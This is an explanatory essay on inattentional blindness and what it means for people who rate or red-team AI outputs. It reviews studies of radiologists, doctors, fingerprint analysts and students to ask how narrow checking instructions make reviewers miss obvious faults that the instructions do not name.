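# Inattentional blindness in people who check AI outputs

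## What inattentional blindness is and how it differs from other misses

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible because attention is on another task. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with brief displays and short films. It may also matter for people who check the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Suppose a company asks a rater (a person who scores, compares or marks up AI outputs) to flag every chatbot answer that is rude to the user. One answer is polite, but its second sentence plainly recommends ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller. The rater may well pass the answer without noticing the dose. How often do instructions like this make people miss other obvious failures, and which instructions help them notice more?

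In this example, rudeness is the assigned failure because the instructions name it, and the dangerous dose is an unassigned failure because they don't. A narrow instruction names one failure type or a short list, while a broad instruction asks for many types or for anything wrong.

Some raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Others score a single answer against set criteria or mark the sentence where it goes wrong. Developers train models on these judgements and use them to decide whether a model is fit for release. Red-teamers try to make an AI system fail, for instance by coaxing it into explaining how to build a weapon, and record the failures. Raters and red-teamers often work from narrow instructions, for good reasons. Two raters will agree more readily on whether an answer is rude than on whether it is bad. A team can count one well-defined fault in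 each version of a model and compare the totals. Narrow instructions also let people judge only the subjects they know, since someone who can judge chemistry may not be able to judge law.

### The laboratory findings

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, the psychologists who coined the term, flashed a cross on a screen and asked viewers to judge whether its horizontal or vertical arm was longer. After a few trials, another object appeared with the cross without warning, and the experimenters asked straight afterwards whether the viewer had seen anything else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that 25 to 75% of people miss the object under typical conditions.

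Much of that range comes from where the cross and the object were on the screen. Simons and Chabris (1999) report in *Gorillas in our midst* that about a quarter of viewers missed the object when they were looking straight at the cross and the object appeared a little to one side. About three quarters missed it when the cross was off to the side and the object appeared exactly where they were looking. People can therefore look directly at something without noticing it. They usually noticed their own name, but not when one letter was changed.

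Simons and Chabris studied inattentional blindness in longer and more natural events. They analysed the answers of 192 viewers, nearly all of them students, who each watched one 75-second film of two teams passing basketballs. One team wore white shirts and the other black, and the viewer counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a full gorilla suit walked through the players and was in view for five seconds. Overall, 46% of viewers missed the event. Half of the films showed the players and the intruder as see-through, superimposed images, which made the event harder to spot, but a third of viewers missed it in the ordinary films too. The miss rate was 36% when viewers kept a single tally and 55% when they had the harder task of counting bounced and thrown passes separately. In one extra film, the gorilla stopped, faced the camera and thumped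 its chest, and six of 12 new viewers missed it.

The team people watched also mattered. The gorilla was black, and 58% of those who followed the black team noticed it, against 27% of those who followed the white team. The choice of team made little difference for the umbrella woman, who wore pale colours unlike either team's. Hults and colleagues recount that the psychologist Steven Most and colleagues found the same thing with plain shapes on a screen. People who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones were more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey object than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed for people who tracked white shapes. The features a person is prepared to notice because the task makes them relevant are called an attentional set. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues had people count how often black or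 white squares bounced off the edges of a box. When an extra shape crossed the screen, 29% missed it if it was the colour they were tracking, compared with 87% if it was the other colour.

By analogy, a rater who is alert to insults has an attentional set for hostile wording, and a polite sentence that contains a lethal dose has none of the features in that set. The analogy is limited because the experiments varied colour and brightness in displays that flashed or moved, whereas a rater reads static text and can reread it. Judging tone also requires taking in the sentence to some degree, so the dangerous words are part of what the rater must attend to, unlike a gorilla among basketball players. This could make failures that raters weren't assigned to look for easier to catch in text. But recognising a wrong dose takes some special knowledge, which recognising a gorilla does not.

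An object's importance alone does not seem to keep people from missing it. Hults and colleagues cite a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun in plain sight on the dashboard.

### What counts as inattentional blindness

Hults and colleagues call a miss inattentional blindness only if it meets three conditions. The object must be entirely unexpected, people must be able to do their main task without detecting it, and the experimenter must measure noticing directly, either by asking people or by recording an action that unambiguously shows they noticed.

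Many of the medical studies that Hults and colleagues reviewed did not fully meet these conditions. An experimenter gets only one good trial per person, because anyone who has noticed a strange object, or been asked about one, will be half looking for another. Hults and colleagues fault a study that put a gorilla into three X-ray images in a series, because the last two were no longer surprises to anyone who had spotted the first. They also exclude cases where a person checks an X-ray for a fracture but has been told to report anything else abnormal, since every abnormality is then part of the task.

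Most of what happens to raters would not meet the strict definition of inattentional blindness. People who rate chatbot answers for a living know that chatbots invent facts, so an invented fact is hardly unexpected, even when the instructions cover only rudeness. A rater who finds one dangerous dose in the morning will be more alert to similar errors that afternoon. An instruction to look for any kind of failure rules out inattentional blindness by definition, because it makes every failure part of the task, but raters can still miss failures. It is safest to treat the laboratory phenomenon as the pure, extreme form of something that occurs in a less pure form in checking work.

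Distinguishing inattentional blindness from other misses matters because the causes may need different remedies. Hults and colleagues concede, however, that a patient is no better off for knowing which kind of lapse left a wire inside them. People who score well on tests of attention and working memory do better at many attention tasks, but a meta-analysis of 74 samples found little sign that these scores predict who notices a truly unexpected object. If that holds for raters, hiring the most attentive candidates would help catch the failures they know to look for but would do little to help them notice unexpected ones.

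### Other ways to miss a failure

Several other lapses produce the same blank on the rating form.

Under divided attention, a person knows to look for several things but cannot give them all enough attention. For example, a rater who has to check each answer for rudeness, false claims and leaked personal data might miss a home address while verifying a date. This is not inattentional blindness, because the rater knew to look for personal data.

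A subsequent search miss is the failure to find a second target after finding a first. For example, a rater might mark an invented reference in the first paragraph of an answer and miss another in the fourth. Radiologists have known about this problem, as "satisfaction of search", for over 50 years. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, report that it can account for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology. They review three explanations: people stop looking too soon, they keep looking for more of the same, or the first target takes up attention and memory. Each explanation has some support, but none accounts for all the findings. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, have since reported new evidence that people stop too soon, from a task in which participants looked for faint faces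 hidden in forest scenes. The size of the effect is uncertain. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual way of calculating it is biased. When they corrected for this bias in two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer significant.

Another kind of miss is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss known targets more often when the targets are rare. For example, a rater checking for leaked phone numbers, which appear in one answer in two thousand, may get so used to clicking "no" that they miss one. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe) gives the example of breast screening, where three or four cases in a thousand are cancers. When targets are rare, people stop searching earlier and also need more evidence before they report one. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe,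 2022) stresses the second change: people can still see the target as well as before but are less willing to report it.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output or advice with too little checking, and it can happen without a competing task. For example, a rater might approve an answer because a checking program put a green tick beside it, without opening the source the answer cites. Wolfe and colleagues write that people ignore a computer aid that raises too many false alarms, and that with one that is nearly always right, they may lose the skill they need when it fails.

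In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific pictured objects and, at the same time, for any member of certain categories. They missed 4% of the specific objects and 35% of the category members, although they had known about both from the start. Wolfe and colleagues explain that deciding a lemon is a fruit takes longer than recognising one particular picture, and the searcher moves on before the slower decision is complete. If the finding extends to text, a rater told to look for "anything else wrong with the answer", which is a very broad category, will still miss many failures.

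### Not seeing, not reporting, not being heard

Three things can keep a failure from reaching the people who could act on it. The rater may not see the dangerous dose. The rater may see it but not report it, out of doubt or because the form has no box for it. Or the rater may describe it in a comment that nobody reads, while the team looks only at the average score for rudeness, and improving the rater's attention won't fix that.

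It is hard to tell whether someone failed to see something or saw it and didn't report it. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) separates perceptual errors, where inattention has perhaps reduced the gorilla to a dark smudge, from errors that arise after seeing, such as forgetting or lack of confidence. Explicit instructions or different incentives can make an under-confident observer more willing to report what they saw, but someone who failed to perceive it needs a better way of searching.

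The same group tried to measure how much apparent inattentional blindness is under-reporting. Researchers usually ask a yes-or-no question such as "did you notice anything unusual?", and a cautious person with a vague impression may answer no. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, they ran five experiments on over 25,000 people, with one critical trial each. The first used Mack and Rock's cross, with a red line as the surprise. Of 374 people, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said they noticed nothing, 63.6% picked the correct side, where guessing would give 50%. Later experiments found similar results for the colour of a line, and for the colour and shape (though not the position) of an object that moved across the screen for five seconds.

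In three of the experiments, some people saw no extra object at all and still had to answer the question. Their answers give a false-alarm rate, which makes it possible to separate how well people can tell a real object from nothing, their sensitivity, from how inclined they are to say yes. Let H be the share who say yes when an object was there and F the share who say yes when it was not, and let z convert a share into units of the standard normal curve. Then

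sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero means no bias, and a positive c means a bias towards answering no. In the fifth experiment H was 0.71 and F was 0.073, so z(H) is about 0.55 and z(F) about −1.45. That gives a sensitivity of about 2.0 and a bias, c, of 0.45. Each person gave only one answer, so Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers as if they came from one observer. The positive c therefore means that people, as a group, lean towards denying that they saw anything.

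eLife published two reviewers' reports with Nartker and colleagues' paper, and both reviewers thought its conclusions went further than the data supported. One reviewer recalculated the rate of inattentional blindness. Of the 107 people in the first experiment who said no, 68 picked the correct side and 39 the wrong one. If 39 guessed wrong, about 39 others guessed right by luck, which leaves 29 who presumably had seen something. Counting those 29 as noticers lowers the rate from 28.6% to 20.9%. By the same method, the rates in the five experiments were too high by roughly one to eight percentage points. The same reviewer objected that the experiments had no full-attention trial, so nobody knows how many of the online participants could see the object when they were looking for it. The other reviewer pointed out that many of the best-known studies did not rely on a single question. Simons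 and Chabris asked four, ending with whether the viewer had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen, and only one person who had missed the event on the first question reported it on a later one. Better-than-chance guesses might also come from unconscious processing.

Nartker and colleagues reply that the corrected percentages assume a person either saw the object or did not, whereas they think awareness comes in degrees. The reviewers seem to have the stronger argument about the size of the effect, since most of the inattentional blindness remains after the correction. There is good evidence, though, that participants lean towards answering no, and this bias could easily be stronger at work than in the laboratory. Participants lost nothing by saying yes, but a rater who has a half-formed doubt about a dose, and instructions that mention only rudeness, has some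 reason not to report it.

### The effect of narrowing

A miss rate is the share of reviewers who don't report a failure that is present, or the share of failures that go unreported. It includes both failures that the rater never saw and failures that the rater saw but didn't report. Suppose that 100 raters with the rudeness instruction read the answer with the dangerous dose, and 60 of them don't report it. The miss rate is 60% of raters, but that figure doesn't show whether the instruction caused the misses. Perhaps many of the raters don't know what a safe dose is, and would have passed the answer under any instruction. They may have been tired, or paid per answer. Some misses also happen however clear the task is. Li and colleagues note that people routinely miss 5 to 10% of the letter Ts in a plain display of Ls, even when finding the T is their only task. In their simplest experiment,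 these errors were close to random, in that missing a T in one display did not make a person more likely to miss it when the same display was shown again.

What the instruction does shows only in a comparison. The effect of narrowing is a difference between two miss rates:

effect of narrowing = miss rate for unassigned failures under a narrow instruction − miss rate for the same failures under a broad instruction

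If another 100 raters read the same answer with the instruction to report anything wrong, and 55 miss the dose, the effect of narrowing is 5 percentage points and most of the misses have another cause. If only 15 miss it, the effect is 45 points. This comparison is valid only if both groups read the same answers under the same conditions and the organisers assign the instructions at random. Otherwise the more experienced staff might have received the broad instruction. The organisers also need to know in advance which failures are there, so they insert known faults, called planted failures, into the material. They must also count false alarms, which are reports of failures that are not there, because a rater who flags every answer misses nothing.

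Laboratory studies make a similar comparison. Mack and Rock followed the surprise trial with one in which people ignored the cross and looked for the object, and they measured inattentional blindness as the difference between the shares who noticed it on the two trials. In an early film study by Ulric Neisser and a colleague, described by Simons and Chabris, only six of 28 people who were following a ball game reported a woman with an umbrella, while people who watched without a task always noticed her. The gap is probably smaller for raters, because a rater with a broad instruction has many things to look for and may not know what they are, whereas the laboratory comparison groups either had nothing else to do or knew exactly what to look for. No known experiment has measured the effect of narrowing on raters of AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from other people who check things for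 a living, and the largest body of it concerns radiologists.

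## Radiologists told to look for lung nodules

Radiologists search images for signs of disease, usually for a stated reason, and have a professional duty to report anything else serious they find. Raters also check material for faults with a purpose in mind, but a rater whose instructions cover only rudeness has no comparable duty. If anything, radiologists should be less prone to inattentional blindness than raters.

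The two most relevant experiments used chest computed tomography (CT) scans, which are stacks of cross-sectional images, or slices. Radiologists scroll through the stack looking for lung nodules, small growths that may be early cancers. The task is hard, and radiologists found only 55% of the nodules in one experiment and 58% in the other.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) gave 24 radiologists five lung scans and asked them to search for nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Hults and colleagues report that 20 of the 24 (83%) missed it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at the gorilla. A control experiment showed that people who were looking for the gorilla could see it, so a poor image doesn't explain the misses.

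The gorilla was less conspicuous than its size suggests. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022) note in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* that it appeared on only five of the last scan's 239 slices, fainter on some than on others, and that the radiologists had about three minutes per scan. The sample of 24 was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 64 to 93%.

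The more serious limitation, for anyone who writes instructions for raters, is that every radiologist received the same instruction. Without a second group told to report anything unusual, nobody can say how many of the 20 misses came from the instruction. A broad instruction might not have prevented them all. In an online survey, Hults and colleagues asked 699 anaesthetists and trainees to review five simulated patients and "highlight remarkable findings". One chest X-ray had a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart, and only 34 people (4.9%) mentioned it. Some of the others may have seen it but not mentioned it, because the researchers asked only for any comments on the last case, and a gorilla would have seemed out of place in a survey about anaesthesia.

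Radiologists also never need to find a gorilla. The radiologist E. James Potchen had earlier shown that people in his profession can overlook a missing collarbone on a chest X-ray. That is a real abnormality, but an absence may be harder to notice than something added, and neither a gorilla nor a missing collarbone is much like a tumour.

### A breast tumour in a lung scan

*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) used real disease instead of a gorilla and compared two instructions. It comes closer than any other radiology paper to measuring the effect of narrowing what radiologists are told to look for.

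The researchers tested 50 radiologists, half of them still in training, at a professional meeting and at hospitals in Salt Lake City and Sydney. Each radiologist read a practice scan and then six more, and had to click on every nodule at least 3 mm across. The researchers did not mention other abnormalities. The last scan came from a real patient who had 11 nodules, swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 cm across. The tumour was visible on 17 of the 66 slices and was about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. The researchers chose this patient because both extra abnormalities were easy to see at the display settings radiologists use for lungs.

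After the last scan, the radiologists answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the case seemed different from the others, whether they had noticed any other medically relevant findings, whether it showed signs of breast cancer, and whether it showed signs of swollen lymph nodes. The team counted an abnormality as missed if the radiologist answered no to the question that named it. By that measure, 33 of the 50 radiologists missed the tumour and 15 missed the swollen lymph nodes.

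This scoring is generous to the radiologists. Two of the 17 who said yes when asked about breast cancer had also said they noticed no other relevant findings, as had three of the 35 who said yes when asked about swollen lymph nodes. The direct question may have prompted them to say yes. If those answers count as misses, the miss rate rises from 66% to 70% for the tumour and from 30% to 36% for the lymph nodes.

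To check whether the abnormalities were harder to see than they had believed, Williams and colleagues recruited 30 other radiologists for an online study. These radiologists read two scans, one normal and one from the same patient, and ticked what they found on a list: lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, or no major findings. Only one of the 30 missed the tumour, and three missed the lymph nodes.

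| Abnormality | Missed when told to mark nodules | Missed when given the list | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour | 33 of 50 (66%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 63 | 43 to 75 |
| Swollen lymph nodes | 15 of 50 (30%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 20 | 1 to 35 |

The intervals in the table come from Newcombe's method for the difference between two shares. Let p₁ be the miss rate of the radiologists who marked nodules and p₂ the miss rate of those who had the list. Wilson's formula, which works well in small samples, gives each rate its own 95% interval, from l to u. Then

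lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²]

upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²]

For the tumour, p₁ is 66% (interval 52.2 to 77.6%) and p₂ is 3.3% (interval 0.6 to 16.7%). The square roots are 19.2 and 11.9 points, so the limits are about 43 and 75 points. Even at the lower limit, the gap for the tumour is very large. The result for the lymph nodes is much less certain. Its lower limit is barely above zero, and the significance test that Williams and colleagues used gave a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

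The breast tumour was bigger than the lymph nodes but easier to miss, which Williams and colleagues attribute to its location. The lymph nodes were inside the chest wall, where the radiologists were looking for nodules, and the tumour was outside it. Eye tracking weakly supports this explanation. Radiologists who detected the tumour had looked at it for 2.3 seconds on average, and those who missed it for half a second, but individuals varied so much that the team did not regard the difference as established. Many of those who missed the tumour may therefore have barely looked at it, unlike the 12 radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it. A rater could make the same kind of error by concentrating on an answer's opening, where the tone is set, and skimming the table at the end.

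### Naming a finding and asking for anything

The 63-point difference may not be entirely the effect of narrowing the instructions, because the groups differed in several other ways and the confidence intervals account only for chance. The researchers did not assign radiologists to the groups at random. They recruited the online group later, through emails, social media and word of mouth, and it had fewer trainees and fewer chest specialists. The online group read two scans on their own computers, while the other group read seven on a laptop in a laboratory, with their chins on a rest.

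Few of these differences seem likely to explain such a large gap. Among the 50 who marked nodules, neither experience nor a chest speciality made much difference to who saw the tumour, and an unsuitable home monitor would have made it harder to see. Workload is a more likely cause, because one group had to find and click on each of 11 nodules, after doing the same on earlier scans, while the other only had to tick a box if there were any nodules. In the basketball film, a harder counting task raised the miss rate even though viewers still followed the same team. Some of the 63-point gap could likewise come from how demanding the nodule task was rather than how narrow it was.

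The bigger problem is that the list named a breast mass, so the online group had been told to look for the tumour. The same problem would arise if one group of raters flagged rude chatbot answers while another ticked any of five faults, one of which was "recommends a dangerous dose". If the second group caught the dose, that would show that the dose was easy to recognise and that naming it helped, but not what raters would catch if they were told to report anything wrong. Hults and colleagues left the online study out of their review because its participants knew to look for a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes.

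The list may also have encouraged false alarms. Fourteen of the 30 ticked pneumonia for the patient with the tumour, but Williams and colleagues do not say whether that patient had it, so these may not have been false alarms. No one reported a breast mass or swollen lymph nodes on the normal scan.

Hults and colleagues describe 60 patients whose brain scans showed a particular kind of lesion. Neuroradiologists who read the scans in their routine work missed the lesions in 21 patients, or 35%. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, a miss rate of 7.5%. The routine readers thus did worse with a broader, open-ended task than the two radiologists did when searching for a named target. People sometimes cite this as a case of inattentional blindness, but no narrow instruction blinded the routine readers, unless the reason for the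 scan acted as one. All the patients had bleeding in the brain, so the routine readers may have found the bleeding and then missed the lesions, which would be a subsequent search miss.

Naming the target also helped in an older experiment. In *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs* (1986), readers detected more abnormalities when a prompt suggested the correct category than when they had no prompt. Plausible but wrong prompts led to very few false alarms, though the pneumonia ticks are a reason not to rely too heavily on that finding. Both results suggest that a specific hint helps a lot when it is right.

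In a later experiment, which Hults and colleagues also review, Williams and several of the same colleagues tested whether a hint about one organ makes radiologists miss abnormalities in another. They showed 37 radiologists abdominal CT scans and told 18 of them that the patients were possible liver donors and the other 19 that they were possible kidney donors. Four scans were normal, two showed a liver abnormality and two showed a kidney abnormality. Every radiologist had to report any region that caused concern and explain why. The radiologists searched the organ named in the hint more thoroughly, but they did not detect significantly more of its abnormalities. They missed about 6% more in the other organ, but that difference could be due to chance.

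The donor experiment is consistent with the breast tumour one, because the cue was only background information and the instruction covered anything of concern. That instruction seems to have kept the radiologists alert to the organ they were not focusing on, or at least to have kept the harm from the cue small. With only 37 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate harm. The result suggests that a team could tell raters its main worry without causing many extra misses, as long as it also asks them to report any other problem. For example, "We are mostly worried about rudeness, but report any problem" may be a much safer instruction than "flag rude answers".

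In the donor experiment, radiologists given the broad instruction to report anything of concern found an average of only 1.76 of the four abnormalities, missing 56%. By comparison, 3% of radiologists missed the breast tumour when a list named it. Similarly, people in the picture-search experiments missed far more members of a broad category than specific objects.

The apparent effect of narrowing the instruction depends heavily on the comparison. The radiologists who marked nodules missed the tumour 66% of the time. If radiologists with a broad instruction would have missed it as rarely as those with the list, narrowing raised the miss rate by 63 percentage points. The increase is 31 points if they would have missed it as often as routine readers missed the brain lesions, and 10 points if they would have missed it as often as the donor group missed abnormalities. None of these figures is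 an estimate of the true effect, because a 9.1 cm tumour is presumably easier to spot than most of the other abnormalities. That favours the upper half of the range, but 63 points is best treated as close to the maximum effect for this tumour, and the true effect could be a good deal smaller.

Other cases in the review show that a miss rate can mislead without a comparison. When asked to look for a melanoma and rule it out, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs that a metallic object had poisoned the eye with iron. The 11 might also have missed the signs if asked an open question, so the miss rate alone doesn't show that the narrow question had an effect. In another study, only about a quarter of radiologists' initial reports mentioned an extra rib on a scan taken for another purpose. Since an extra rib may not matter to the patient, some radiologists may well have seen it and left it out.

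Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of diagnostic images contain an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan, and many such abnormalities are of no medical importance. Some doctors therefore want radiologists to concentrate on specific tasks and report fewer unrelated abnormalities. Teams that rate chatbot answers have a similar reason to narrow the task when they don't want hundreds of comments about punctuation. Williams and colleagues warn that a narrower focus could also make radiologists miss tumours. They suggest that courts judging whether a radiologist was negligent should consider the instructions the radiologist received, since two thirds of their participants missed a large cancer while looking for a different one. They do not recommend withholding the patient's history, which helps radiologists find the abnormalities it points to.

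### Whether expertise helps

Checking for failures that take special knowledge to recognise, such as a wrong dose, requires experts. But the near-perfect score of the online group suggests that the radiologists who missed the breast tumour knew enough to recognise it. The remaining question is whether further expertise makes people who can already recognise a failure more likely to notice it when they are looking for something else.

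Experience made no visible difference to whether the radiologists saw the tumour. Those who saw it had 12.8 years of experience on average, and those who missed it had 12.1. The two groups also found nearly the same share of nodules, about 60% and 58%. Williams and colleagues calculated that the data on experience were about three times as likely if experience made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence at best. The much larger survey with the gorilla in the X-ray showed no advantage from experience either. Among anaesthetists with up to five years of experience, 5.4% reported the gorilla, compared with 2.7% of those with 16 years or more, although the 2.7% was just two people.

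Ekelund and colleagues combined 14 samples, totaling 1,153 people, that compared experts with novices. The experts included radiologists, police officers, basketball players and paramedics, each doing a task from their own field. Among novices, 62% missed the unexpected object, compared with 56% of experts. The odds of noticing it were 1.33 times as high for experts as for novices, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest disadvantage for experts to a substantial advantage. One correction for unsuccessful studies that may have gone unpublished reduced the odds ratio to 1.06, with even more uncertainty.

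The effect also varies widely between studies. Ekelund and colleagues estimate that the true odds ratio in a new study could lie anywhere from 0.26 to 6.76. They expected experts to do best when the unexpected object belonged to their field, as a gun does for a police officer, but found no evidence of this. If anything, experts had a clearer advantage with irrelevant objects such as gorillas. That pattern may be due to chance, since there were only nine samples for one kind of object and five for the other.

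Ekelund and colleagues doubt that the tasks in these studies were easy for the experts, which may explain why expertise helped so little. They accept that easier tasks leave more attention for other things, which is the usual reason for expecting experts to notice more. But radiologists searching for nodules still missed nearly half of them, although they did better than untrained people. Similarly, years of practice might make a rater better at judging whether a medical answer is complete, but if the judgement still takes full concentration, little attention will be left for noticing an unrelated fault.

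Expertise can even make people notice less. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students and qualified anaesthetists watched a video of a simulated operation and reported any abnormalities. When the patient's head moved, 83% of the students noticed, compared with 42% of the anaesthetists. The instruction was broad, but the researchers also provided a list of normal heart and breathing values, and the anaesthetists may have concentrated on the signs that usually matter in their work.

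In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) tested this explanation more directly with 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices. For each of six pairs of prints, participants decided whether both prints came from the same finger. In the last pair, one print contained the outline of a gorilla. For half of the participants, the gorilla was 1 cm tall and near the edge of the print. For the others, it covered nearly the whole print and looked like ridges thickened by extra pressure. Analysts learn to disregard such thickening because pressure varies between prints.

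Nine of 20 novices noticed the large gorilla, compared with only two of 20 analysts. Four novices and six analysts noticed the small gorilla, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysts spent an average of 108 seconds on the last pair, about twice as long as the novices, so they had not rushed. They also answered 93% of the print-matching questions correctly, compared with 69% for the novices.

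The finding about the large gorilla depends on who counts as having noticed it. Robson and Tangen included people who mentioned it while comparing the prints and people who said yes to one of three later questions. If only the first group counts, the analysts and novices no longer differ significantly. Professionals may have been more reluctant to mention a gorilla during a serious task. But everyone who said yes later could describe where the gorilla was and what it looked like, which supports the broader count. The analysts were also about 20 years older than the novices on average, and people may miss more unexpected objects as they age, but age alone would not easily explain why the analysts did worse only with the large gorilla.

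Robson and Tangen regard the analysts' misses as a by-product of skill, since ignoring differences in pressure helps analysts match prints. Raters also learn what to ignore. Someone who has scored thousands of answers for factual accuracy, and was told to disregard style, may stop noticing a change of tone that would alarm a newcomer. No one has tested this on raters, and fingerprint analysts develop their habits over years of training. Still, the possibility is a reason to include some people who are new to the task when checking for unassigned failures, provided they know enough to recognise them.

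## Doctors reading reports and students analysing data

Most AI outputs are text, not images like lung scans and fingerprints, and an unexpected fault may be easier to catch in text. There is less research on text than on images, and only some of the research on text compares different instructions.

### An out-of-place sentence in a radiology report

In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports. Most of the doctors worked in internal, emergency or family medicine, and two thirds were still in training. The doctors had three minutes per report to describe any abnormalities, grade how serious the findings were and suggest next steps. All four reports described disease that needed some follow-up.

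One report also contained a sentence unrelated to the scan, between a remark about the bones and one about wear in the spine. The researchers randomly assigned 46 doctors to a version with a normal finding from an eye examination: "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light." The other 44 got a version with a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead."

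Ten of the 46 doctors reported the eye examination (a 78% miss rate), and 33 of the 44 reported the television line (a 25% miss rate). The difference is 53 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33 to 67 points. The paper's prose and table are inconsistent about which version of the packet held which sentence, but only these denominators produce the published percentages.

Kates and colleagues explain the difference by how much each sentence stands out to a reader with a doctor's expectations. The eye sentence has the same vocabulary and reassuring tone as the sentences around it, and doctors have seen that phrase many times. It also reads like a normal finding, and someone checking a report for abnormalities moves quickly through those. The fingerprint analysts who missed the large gorilla made a similar mistake, because it looked like the pressure marks they had learned to disregard.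 Faults in AI outputs tend to be plausible in the same way. A chatbot states a wrong dose as fluently as a right one, so the 78% is probably the more relevant figure for raters.

However, that figure may overstate how many doctors failed to notice the sentence. The form asked for abnormalities, and healthy pupils are not an abnormality. A doctor could have noticed the sentence, taken it for a copying error and written nothing. That would have been harder to do with "blink and you're dead". Kates and colleagues accept that some doctors may have noticed without saying so, and they did not ask directly about the sentence. Part of the 53-point gap could therefore be a difference in what doctors reported rather than in what they noticed.

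Research on reading gives some reason to think that many of the misses were real. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* describes two experiments on sentences whose verb doesn't match its subject, as in "the keys was". The error disturbed eye movements only when the readers consciously recognised it. People can apparently read past a mistake with no sign that they registered it, though a grammatical slip is much smaller than a whole stray sentence.

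Even the doctors who reported the sentence did little about it. Most underlined it, circled it or copied it out. One called it a typo, and another wrote "ha, ha, ha" and drew a smiley face. Of the 43 who reported either sentence, only one mentioned contacting the radiology department, although a stray eye examination could mean that part of the report belongs to another patient.

The experiment doesn't measure the effect of narrowing, because every doctor received the same instruction. That instruction was also fairly broad, so these misses may not count as inattentional blindness under the strict definition from Hults and colleagues. They are still a warning about broad instructions, because most doctors didn't mention the eye sentence when asked for any abnormality. Colleagues who had tried out the materials found the inserted text easily when the researchers told them to look for it. People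 also did well with the breast tumour in the lung scan once they knew what to look for.

Seniority may have helped a little. Among senior doctors, 61% reported the sentence they had been given, compared with 43% of those in training, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in a group of 88.

### A gorilla in a dataset

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) compared a narrow instruction with an open one in an experiment on data analysis. They invented a dataset that supposedly gave the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a waving gorilla. The participants were students on a statistics course in Düsseldorf, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

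One group of students had three hypotheses to test: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and that men who walked more had a higher one. They were then asked whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only, "What do you conclude from the dataset?"

Fourteen of the 19 students with hypotheses missed the gorilla (74%), compared with five of the 14 who had only the open question (36%). Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is an odds ratio. Students without a hypothesis were about two and a half times as likely to find it (64% compared with 26%).

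With 33 students, the result is also shaky. The reported p-value of 0.034 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.04. In a post on a statistics blog, Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau argue that p-values just under 0.05 are weak evidence, and they reanalysed the counts to show it. They calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. It converts the odds a person gave the effect beforehand into the odds they should give it now:

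odds after seeing the data = Bayes factor × odds before

If we assume that having a hypothesis can only make people miss the gorilla more often, the Bayes factor is 5.88, so someone who began at even odds should be about 86% confident that the effect is real. If a hypothesis might also make people miss it less often, the factor drops to 3. The one-sided version seems fairer, since it is hard to see how testing a correlation would help anyone find the gorilla. Wagenmakers and Gronau think the claim is plausible, but they say the effect could be anywhere from huge to tiny and call for a larger experiment.

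Adding an open question to the end of a narrow instruction may not be enough to fix it. The first group of students had such a question, and three quarters of them still missed the gorilla. No group had the hypotheses without the extra question, so it may have helped somewhat, but these students still missed the gorilla more often than those who had only the open question. In the liver and kidney donor experiment, by contrast, a hint about one organ did little measurable harm. The whole task in that experiment was to report anything of concern, whereas the students' open question came after three pieces of work that they could finish and hand in, which may be why it had less effect.

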